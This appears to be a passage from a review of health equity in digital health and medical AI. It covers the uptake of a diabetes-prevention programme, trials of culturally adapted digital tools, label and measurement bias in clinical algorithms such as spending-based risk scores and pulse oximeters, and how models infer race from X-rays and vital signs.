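Involving patients from several ethnic groups in designing a programme doesn't guarantee that members of those groups will use it. *Structured group education programme and accompanying mHealth intervention to promote physical activity* (Khunti, Sukumar and colleagues, 2023) tested Baby Steps, a programme for women who had had gestational diabetes. This form of diabetes appears in pregnancy and raises a woman's later risk of type 2 diabetes about tenfold. Patient groups from several ethnic backgrounds helped develop the programme, which consisted of two group sessions, an activity tracker and a web app with goals, leader boards and a chat forum.

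The trial randomly assigned 293 women in Leicester and Nuneaton to Baby Steps or to a leaflet. Of those who attended the first session, 75% of White women registered for the app, compared with 48% of ethnic minority women, most of whom were South Asian. Women received their access code at that session, and ethnic minority women were less likely to attend it, so the registration gap among all women assigned to the programme was wider. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

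| | White women | Ethnic minority women |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the programme | 87 | 56 |
| Attended the first session | 77 | 40 |
| Registered for the app | 58 | 19 |
| Registered, as a share of those attending | 75% | 48% |
| Registered, as a share of those assigned | 67% | 34% |

These are small groups. Among women who attended, the true gap in registration could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 46 percentage points.

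The trial excluded women who couldn't speak or read English and women without internet access, so the usual explanations for such a gap, language and internet access, are less likely to apply here. Khunti and colleagues list other barriers for mothers in this position, including work, a lack of childcare and a belief that their risk of diabetes is low, but did not test whether these explained the ethnic difference.

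The trial is also a weak test of cultural tailoring. Morsy, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Weight management interventions for pregnant women from minority ethnic populations*, note that it is unclear from the published account how much say ethnic minority women had in decisions, or whether the team adapted the content for any cultural group.

After a year, women in the programme were slightly more active than the others, by the equivalent of about 500 steps a day, but the difference was not statistically significant. They reported more confidence about exercising, less anxiety and a better quality of life. The effect on activity did not differ significantly by ethnicity or by how much the women engaged with the programme, though these comparisons involved few people.

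*Structured group education programme and accompanying mHealth intervention to promote physical activity* (Highton, Funnell and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-year follow-up of the same women, in which about half took part. The gain in confidence had shrunk and was no longer significant. The difference in activity was now equivalent to about 1,000 steps a day, but only 80 women had usable tracker data and the result could still have been due to chance. Among 102 women with blood sugar records, type 2 diabetes had developed in 4 of 48 in the programme and 6 of 54 in the comparison group. The risk ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.23 to 2.50), so the programme might have cut the risk by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

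### Trials of culturally adapted digital care

Reviews that pool many trials could in principle answer questions that single studies can't. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) reviews 13 randomised trials of websites, apps and text messages adapted for a new cultural group. The trials covered smoking, exercise, diet, alcohol and sexual health. They included 10,747 people, but 8,000 of them were in a single Chinese trial on smoking.

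To compare trials with different outcomes, the reviewers used a standardised effect size:

g ≈ (average in the adapted group − average in the control group) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with control groups that also received some kind of support, the effect on health behaviour was 0.10 within six months (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.40) and 0.20 in the longer term (−0.11 to 0.51). Both intervals include zero and effects large enough to be worthwhile. Results varied so much between trials that their average is hard to interpret.

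Physical activity was the exception, with a long-term effect of 0.48 across three American trials with 296 people in total. One tested a website for inactive Latina women, another sent text messages to Latino men, and the third gave Filipino Americans with diabetes an app and social media support and involved their families.

These trials can't show that the adaptation itself caused the gain, because each compared an adapted exercise programme with no exercise programme. The Latina controls received a Spanish website about other health topics, the Latino male controls got texts and leaflets on other topics, and the Filipino American controls got only a fitness tracker. An ordinary exercise website in plain Spanish might have worked as well as the adapted one.

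None of the 13 trials in Balci and colleagues' review compared an adapted tool with its original version. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* misreads the review as concluding that adapted tools were no better than unadapted ones. *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* (Spanhel, Balci and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 articles on adapted digital mental health tools, and none of those compared an adapted tool directly with the original either.

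Adapted care has better results when people deliver it in person. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* reports an average effect of 0.45 across 76 studies of adapted mental health care for ethnic minorities, and effects of 0.23 to 0.75 in later reviews. One reason may be that a therapist can keep adjusting to the person in the room, while a website's adaptations stay fixed. Even for in-person care, many reviews don't describe the adaptations well enough to show which parts helped, according to *Cultural Adaptations to the Assessment and Treatment of Trauma Experiences*.

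Balci and colleagues reviewed 13 trials of digital adaptations. Nine made only surface changes, and four also made deep ones. There were too few trials to test whether the deeper changes worked better.

A trial of diet advice for pregnant women with obesity suggests that inclusive design might help. Morsy and colleagues describe how advice from counsellors at eight British clinics led the women to eat less processed food and fewer snacks. The advice did not change another eating pattern, which included plantain, cassava and rice and was most common among Black women. Women who ate this way had about 2.5 times the odds of gestational diabetes, whatever their ethnicity. Morsy and colleagues suspect that the advice had little effect on this pattern because it did not cover traditional African and Caribbean dishes.

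### Tailoring, access or novelty

Easier access is the best-supported explanation for the gains so far. The NHS chatbot had no ethnic tailoring, yet referrals rose most among Asian and Black patients. If some groups face more obstacles to asking for help, removing an obstacle for everyone can help those groups most. But a general improvement can also widen a gap, as the registrations for Baby Steps suggest. Finding out which has happened requires counting users by ethnic group.

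Tailoring and access also overlap. A Spanish version of an English website is a cultural adaptation, but it also lets people who read only Spanish use the site. The evidence is weakest for changes that affect only how a tool feels, such as a character's race or name, and some women in the breast-screening experiment found such changes insulting. These changes are therefore a poor first choice for a developer with a limited budget.

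Novelty could explain part of any early gain. The main NHS comparison covered only the first three months after each launch, when the chatbot may have attracted people who had put off seeking help for years, and growth might have slowed once they had come forward. People kept using the chatbot well after that, and more than 157,000 referred themselves through it between September 2021 and March 2023, but there is no comparison group for that total. The loss of confidence after Baby Steps is another reason to follow people for longer.

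One trial could separate the three explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to the existing form, a plain chatbot or a tailored chatbot with the same functions and prominence on the website. Comparing the form with the plain chatbot would show the effect of access, and comparing the two chatbots would show the effect of tailoring. Following people for a year or more would show whether either gain lasted.

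Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of overdue women get a mammogram after using a plain chatbot, and the developer hopes that tailoring will raise this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05²

women for each version, or nearly 1,400. Langevin and colleagues had about 100. The calculation covers only one ethnic group, so comparing the effect of tailoring between groups would take many more people. Detecting fewer cancer deaths would take far more again, and for that reason most trials will have to count attendance instead. Attendance is a reasonable substitute for health when earlier trials have already shown that the care itself works.

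## How do medical records pass racial bias to a model?

Good design can bring more people to a health tool, but the tool's predictions depend on the medical records its developers trained it on. Those records show what clinicians spent, tested, measured and wrote down, which can all differ between equally ill patients of different races. A developer who treats the records as a full account of a patient's illness builds those differences into the model. Some groups also have far fewer records for a model to learn from.

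### Spending as a label for illness

Many American hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses a care-management programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Companies rarely let outsiders examine them, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the inputs, scores and patients' later health records for one of the most widely used tools.

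The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

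At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

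The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But spending understated how ill Black patients were. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, with lower bills for surgery and specialists and higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that insurance doesn't remove, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and doctors' biases.

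Two invented patients show how a correct prediction of spending can lead to an unfair decision. Anna and Ruth are both 58, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. Anna sees two specialists and had a planned operation, so her care cost $14,000 last year. Ruth can't get time off work for specialist appointments, and her care cost $8,000, mostly for one emergency visit. The algorithm predicts that Anna's care will cost $15,000 next year and Ruth's $9,000. The programme assigns a nurse to anyone whose predicted cost is above $12,000, so Anna gets one and Ruth does not. Both predictions turn out to be exactly right, so an audit that compares predictions with spending finds no error. If the algorithm had instead been trained to predict how many illnesses would flare up, it might have predicted three for each woman, and any cutoff would have admitted both or neither.

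The size of the distortion follows from the spending gap. Suppose spending rises in proportion to illness, and a Black patient's care costs k times as much as an equally ill White patient's. At any spending cutoff, a Black patient must be 1/k times as ill as a White patient to qualify. White patients at the hospital cost $7,540 a year on average, so with a gap of $1,801, k is roughly 0.76 and 1/k is about 1.3. That is close to the 26% difference in chronic illnesses that the researchers found at the cutoff.

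Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

More data of the same kind does not remove the bias. The algorithm's manufacturer later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as in the study, and found the same bias. A larger dataset makes the estimate of Ruth's spending more precise, but the model still predicts her spending rather than her need for care.

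### What relabelling can fix

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, but gave each a different label to predict. One label was "avoidable" spending, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each algorithm.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illness in the top 3% |
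|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. This decline in performance was much smaller for avoidable spending, which such a programme might prevent. The top 3% accounted for 18.7% of avoidable spending under the first label and 18.2% under the third.

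The manufacturer then tried changing only the label, to one that combined health with cost. In its national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that relabelling can correct scores, but it comes from a recalculation on past records. The researchers did not yet know whether more Black patients got places, or whether those who did became healthier.

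Developers can compare labels without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. But someone must first suspect that the label is biased. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that spending would pass the usual checks, because hospitals measure it reliably and it predicts future use of care. Those checks don't test whether spending means the same thing for people with unequal access to care.

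A label that seems closer to what patients care about can still introduce bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) discusses a lung-cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening, rather than their chance of cancer. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, so the model may predict a smaller gain for them, which would make the effects of disadvantage a reason to screen them less.

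A label can also leave out an illness. The Framingham score, an early American heart-risk tool, predicted only coronary heart disease, although Black Americans had higher rates of heart failure. The Pooled Cohort Equations also left out heart failure, which PREVENT added.

If developers can't replace a biased label, adding more inputs can worsen the bias. Distance from a hospital, for instance, may help an algorithm predict spending because people who live far away get less care. The algorithm would then lower their scores, even if distance makes them no healthier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management case to study how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected when the label is biased.

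### Illnesses nobody tests for

A count of chronic illnesses is a better label than spending, but it includes only illnesses a clinician has diagnosed. Diabetes can go unnoticed for years. If nobody orders a blood test, the patient's record looks like a healthy person's, and a model learns that people like this patient don't have diabetes.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 people with diabetes. Clinics diagnose 80 of them in Group A and 50 in Group B. A model trained on these records estimates the average risk at 8% in Group A and 5% in Group B, although the true risk is 10% in both. If the model recommends a blood test for people with an estimated risk above 6%, it will send much of Group A for testing and little of Group B. Clinics will then find even fewer of the cases in Group B, and the next version of the model will learn from more lopsided records.

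The hospital data in the spending study suggest that Black patients had fewer chances to be diagnosed than their health warranted. They had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for White patients, yet they made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Doctors usually order routine blood tests at outpatient visits. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness because they had fewer of these visits, the true gap in health at the same score was wider than the one the researchers measured, and even an algorithm trained on chronic illnesses would underestimate Black patients' needs.

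*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes how a clinician's judgement, the local culture and a shortage of resources can influence a recorded diagnosis. Two patients with the same symptoms may therefore have different diagnoses in their records even when both have seen a doctor.

More records from the same clinics would only reinforce the model's 5% estimate. Testing people whom doctors would not otherwise have tested does help. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey that gives participants blood tests. To build an example model of diabetes risk, they used data from about 18,000 adults and counted someone as diabetic if a blood test showed diabetes or a doctor had already diagnosed it. They warn that a model built on earlier diagnoses alone would mostly predict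 who gets diagnosed and could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care.

A survey like this can also show how many cases the clinics miss. If it found that Group B's clinics diagnose only half of all cases, a developer could divide the recorded rate of 5% by 0.5 to get the true rate of 10%. This corrects the group's average, but it may not correct the ranking of people within the group, because the model learned what diabetes looks like from patients who saw a doctor often enough to get a diagnosis.

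### Instruments that read differently on darker skin

A record can be wrong even when a clinician takes a measurement. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from the light that gets through. This works because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the two colours differently. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also affects the light, and readings on darker skin tend to be too high, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The accurate alternative is a laboratory measurement of blood from an artery.

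Researchers have studied this error for decades. In the best-known comparison, published in 2020, Sjoding and colleagues studied 10,001 American hospital patients, including 1,326 Black patients, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. They looked for cases in which the oximeter read between 92% and 96% while the true level was below 88%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives the rates as 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. A smaller study in intensive care found hidden low oxygen in 21.5% of Black patients, 10.2% of White, 9.2% of Asian and 8.6% of Hispanic patients. Some studies have found no effect, including one of 220 patients in which researchers judged skin type by eye against a standard scale.

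This earlier work often used race in place of skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) instead measured skin tone with a light meter in 903 critically ill adults at 24 English hospitals, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin. They compared blood samples with 11,018 readings from five cheap fingertip oximeters that the NHS had lent to people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

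For the same true oxygen level, pulse oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference led to many more missed cases of low oxygen. NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of those with dark skin got a falsely reassuring reading above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% of those with light skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

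Small shifts matter because many patients are close to the cutoff. Suppose that a patient's true level is 92% and that the device's errors follow a bell curve. The chance of a reading above 94% is

1 − Φ((94 − 92 − b) / s)

where b is the average error, s is the spread of the errors (their standard deviation) and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a spread of 2 points and no average error, the device misses 16% of such patients. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, it misses 40%.

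*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) rejects subtracting the average error for Black patients, a form of race correction, because the spread of errors also differs between racial groups. In the formula, a group with no average error but a spread of 3 points would still have 25% of cases missed, compared with 16% in a group with a spread of 2. A race correction would also change the reading for a light-skinned Black patient but not for a dark-skinned South Asian patient.

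Patients in the English study were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can increase the error, so the rates for people at home may be lower. The study also did not test the more sophisticated devices that hospitals use.

### From the oximeter to the model

A false oximeter reading can be an input to a model or distort the labels used to train it. Some models take the reading as an input to estimate the oxygen in arterial blood. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested several of these, and the typical error of the best one was about 5% larger for Black patients than for White patients. Labels can be distorted in the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Sleep laboratories often rate its severity by counting the breathing events that come with a fall in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep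 apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham in which this method counted roughly 20% fewer of the events visible in the airflow for Black participants than for White participants. Laboratories usually classify 15 events an hour as moderate apnoea, so a Black patient with 18 could have a count of about 14 and be labelled "mild". A model trained on such labels would learn to classify similar patients as mild.

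It is less clear how often the error changes treatment. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* linked hidden low oxygen to organ damage and death. But the hospital records did not show the brand of oximeter or the quality of its signal, and very sick patients may have both less accurate readings and worse outcomes. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to isolate the device's effect. Using two large American intensive-care datasets, they estimated how often doctors would have put Black patients on a ventilator if their oxygen had been measured as it would be for White patients, with everything else unchanged. The difference was minimal. The effect on time spent on the ventilator was larger, but its size varied between the datasets. A person using a fingertip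 device at home can't order an arterial blood test when a reading looks wrong, as intensive-care doctors can.

More oximeter readings won't fix the error. A model could in principle learn to correct it from readings paired with blood samples, but attempts so far have not worked reliably. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* used 19,804 such pairs to predict when an oximeter would read at least three points too high. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.73 on the data used to build it and 0.56 on a second dataset.

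A better oximeter looks more promising. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to light sources that emit mixed wavelengths, and calculate that single-wavelength light could minimise it. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a single-wavelength prototype showed almost no difference between dark and light skin, while ordinary oximeters overestimated oxygen on dark skin, and by more as oxygen fell. US regulators have not approved the prototype for patients. Even a perfect oximeter would not correct the false readings already in the records that developers use to train models.

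### What clinicians write in their notes

Language models and some risk scores also learn from clinicians' written notes. "She refused her insulin" and "she declined her insulin because it makes her dizzy" may describe the same event, but the first blames the patient and leaves out the reason. A model that predicts who will follow a treatment plan could learn to treat "refused" as a warning sign. If clinicians use the word more readily for Black patients, the model will rate those patients as less reliable, even if race is removed from the data. The wording can also sway people who read the note. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, cites an experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which the wording of a patient's chart influenced doctors' attitudes and treatment decisions.

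Soetan counted words in hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of a Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012. The rates below are per 10,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

| Word | Notes on White patients | Notes on Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| refused | 7.75 | 15.38 |
| refusing | 1.69 | 6.15 |
| declined | 5.96 | 8.46 |
| requested | 4.49 | 8.46 |
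| difficult | 17.08 | 22.31 |
| agitated | 4.38 | 4.62 |
| cooperative | 4.61 | 3.08 |

"Refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, but the sample was small. The published rates for Black patients are all multiples of about 0.77, which implies roughly 13,000 tokens and only 20 uses of "refused". The same reasoning gives about 89,000 tokens and 69 uses for White patients. With counts this low, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3. The notes on Asian patients contained only about 2,100 tokens, so the absence of "refused" from them means very little.

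The counts also can't show whether Black patients turned down care more often or whether clinicians described them more harshly. When clinicians wrote "refused", "refusing" or "declined", they used the milder "declined" 28% of the time for Black patients and 39% for White patients. That would fit harsher wording for Black patients, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Soetan then tested what ClinicalBERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, had learned from the MIMIC-III notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes, inserted a description such as "Black female" or "White male", hid one word and recorded the probability that the model gave to "refused", "agreed" and other words. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any change in the probability came from the description.

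The notes link Black patients with "refused", but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. It also gave lower probabilities to "declined", "requested" and "agreed" for both Black men and Black women. Soetan interprets this as the model understating Black patients' role in decisions about their own care. Of 32 statistically significant differences between groups, 21 ran against the pattern in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model itself produces most of this bias, so a more balanced set of training notes would probably not remove it.

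That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Many of the comparisons rest on a handful of words in the notes. Explicit phrases such as "Black female" may be rare in the positions where Soetan inserted them, so the model may have reacted partly to an unusual sentence. The word counts cover whole notes, while the model's predictions depend on the particular sentence. The paper reports 32 significant differences but lists only 17 of them. The audit covers one older model from one hospital and doesn't show how the shifts would affect a clinical decision. Still, it shows that a developer can't work out a model's bias just by counting words in its training data.

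More notes in the same style would reinforce any associations the model learns from them. A much larger sample would help researchers measure how the wording differs by race, but measuring the difference would not fix the model. A developer can avoid some of the risk by predicting from test results and medicines instead of free text, but this loses useful details that clinicians record only in words.

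### Too few cases from a group

More data helps when a group has too few cases, as in the collections of skin images used to train models that do worse on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites a review that found only 30% of dermatology AI programs had any data on their use in skin of colour.

A small group does badly partly because of how developers fit a model. The usual procedure looks for the lowest error over all cases together:

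total error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)

Suppose that 95% of the images show light skin and 5% show dark skin. One version of the model is wrong on 10% of the light-skin images and 20% of the dark-skin images, for an overall error rate of 10.5%. Another is wrong on 9% and 35%, for an overall error rate of 10.3%. The procedure picks the second version because its overall error rate is lower, although it is much worse for people with dark skin. If the two groups were the same size, the overall error rates would be 15% and 22%, and the procedure would pick the first.

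The developer could get the same result by giving each dark-skin image 19 times the weight of a light-skin image. But weighting doesn't add variety, so if the collection has only three pictures of a rash on dark skin, the model will learn only those three, however much weight they get. Artificial images are a poor substitute so far. Okwei cites a test of 4,000 AI-generated pictures of skin conditions, in which 10.2% showed dark skin and only 15% were recognisable as the intended condition.

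Small samples also hide the problem. By the margin-of-error formula used for the sexual-health chatbot, a 5% complication rate among 10,000 patients is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Among 400 patients the margin is about 2.1 points, so a tool could be badly wrong for the smaller group and no one could prove it. Many developers don't check for such errors. Okwei reports that only 5 of 84 studies of decision support for surgery analyzed fairness between groups.

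The extra cases must also come from the right patients. Doctors can use an American Heart Association score, which predicts whether someone in hospital with heart failure will die there, to decide who gets intensive care. The score gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because patients who had already seen a heart specialist were more likely to get a place on a cardiology ward, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. The Black patients in the data may therefore have been those with better access to care and a lower risk of dying. If so, adding more patients from the same wards would repeat the mistake. The score could still underestimate the risk for Black patients at safety-net hospitals, which treat many people with little money or no insurance, and a developer would need records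 from those hospitals to find out.

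## Does leaving race out of the data keep it out of the model?

Deleting the race column from a dataset usually leaves most of the information about race in the data, because other variables differ between racial groups and a model can combine them. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are Black and 80% are White, and 60% of the Black patients and 30% of the White patients live in a certain part of town. Knowing that a patient lives there raises the probability that the patient is Black from 20% to 33%. Three independent clues of that strength raise it to 67%, and five raise it to 89%. Real clues overlap, so each adds less, but a medical record contains far more than five.

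If race is associated with the label, fitting gives weight to whichever inputs carry that association, and the model doesn't have to infer anyone's race as a separate step. Developers who remove race from language model prompts face the same problem.

### Race from chest X-rays

Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict self-reported race from three American collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that, for example, a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

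The models scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Chest CT models scored 0.87 and 0.90 on outside data, and a mammogram model scored 0.81 on patients from its own hospital. The researchers then tested the obvious explanations.

| What the model could see | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at best |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
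| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of the variables predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Models could usually predict race from one-ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image. Some could still do so after the researchers had filtered the images until radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were X-rays.

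In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, an AI model judged patients' race, sex and age from 480 X-rays more accurately than three radiologists who each had more than ten years' experience in chest imaging.

Later work has found partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. This discards all anatomy, yet AI could still identify race from the counts. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite research by Lotter that found that the way staff take the picture contributes a lot, including whether the beam enters from the front or the back. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too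 ill to stand. If one group has more of its X-rays taken in bed, the view becomes a clue to race unrelated to the body.

Heart ultrasound gives a weaker signal of race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a model on videos from 99,909 Stanford patients and tested it at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.85, but its AUCs for race were only 0.63 to 0.71. When the researchers made nearly all the White patients in the training data male and nearly all the others female, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, because the model could detect sex instead. In ordinary data, differences in age and disease between racial groups could help a model in the same way. A list of patients' other illnesses, without any images, separated White patients from the rest with an AUC of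 0.62.

### Race from four vital signs

A model can even infer race to some extent from the vital signs that nurses record for every patient. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level from American intensive-care patients treated in 2014 and 2015. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74 and classified about two in three patients correctly. Smaller comparisons of Hispanic patients gave AUCs of 0.67 against White patients and 0.74 against Black patients.

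Part of this comes from the pulse oximeter, which tends to read too high on darker skin. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings plus heart and breathing rates, but fell to 0.60 when oxygen was measured from arterial blood instead. Blood pressure gave nearly the same AUC whether staff measured it with a cuff (0.64) or inside an artery (0.63). How often staff took measurements, which could differ between groups, gave an AUC of only 0.57.

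A model that used only measurements from inside the body still reached 0.64, and the researchers could not explain this. Doctors choose which patients get an arterial line, so the Black and White patients who have one may differ in ways that the matching did not account for.

### Inferring race, using it and causing harm

People often take these results as evidence that medical AI discriminates. That conclusion requires three separate claims to be true: race can be recovered from what a diagnostic model has learned, the model's diagnoses depend on race, and this dependence harms patients.

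An image model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer weighs those features to reach a diagnosis. To test whether race can be recovered from the features, researchers freeze them and train a new final layer to predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why predicting race accurately this way doesn't settle whether the diagnosis depends on it. For example, the same two measurements of a drawing might distinguish both blue from orange and circles from crosses, if each task weighs them differently. A shape detector would then ignore colour even though the features contain it.

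Researchers can test whether a model uses race by removing the race signal and measuring how its diagnoses change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital and six image models, four trained on everyday pictures and two on biomedical ones. Race could be recovered from the models' features with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers then subtracted everything in the features that a simple linear formula could predict from race. The AUC for detecting ten chest conditions fell by only 0.0015. Doing the same for heart failure, which was harder to recover from the features, lowered the AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much.

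These models contained a lot of information about race but hardly used it, at least in its simplest form. A more flexible model could still recover race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may have used race in more complicated ways. The models were also frozen, whereas developers commonly retrain such models for a particular task.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) found that X-ray models were more likely to misclassify sick patients as healthy if the patients were Black, Hispanic, female, young or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many models and found that the more race information a model's features held, the larger its Black–White gap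 in missed cases of fluid around the lungs (a correlation of 0.71).

A correlation across models could have other causes, such as a training setting that affects both quantities. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the race signal directly in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 versions of a model to detect enlarged hearts, increasing the race information in some and reducing it in others. Versions with more race information had larger error gaps between Black and White patients, which is good evidence that the race signal caused part of the gap. Some versions with smaller gaps were just as accurate as the original.

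The same test can also show that a signal isn't causing a performance gap. A skin model was much worse at spotting acne in older patients and held a lot of information about age. Changing the amount of age information made no consistent difference to the gap, so something else was causing it.

Kim and colleagues found the same for race. Across their six models, the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.071 before they removed the simple race signal and 0.070 after. Their result is compatible with Brown's because Brown and colleagues trained their networks for the diagnosis itself and measured errors at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues measured how well frozen models ranked patients.

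Part of the gap in earlier studies came from differences between the patient groups. Glocker and colleagues point out that Black patients in the two main X-ray collections were two to eight years younger on average than the others. In the Boston collection, 38% of Black patients' scans showed no abnormality, compared with 29% of White patients' scans. When they resampled the test images so that the groups matched, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

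Much of the remaining gap may come from the decision threshold. If a model gives one group lower scores overall, that group will have fewer false alarms and more missed cases at a shared threshold, even if the model ranks its patients just as well. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. They found no significant racial difference in ranking in any model, though the groups were small enough that the tests could have missed modest differences. At the shared threshold, however, the median gap in false alarms between the groups with the most and the fewest was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. A network with random, untrained weights showed the same pattern, so the models probably did not have to learn about race to produce it.

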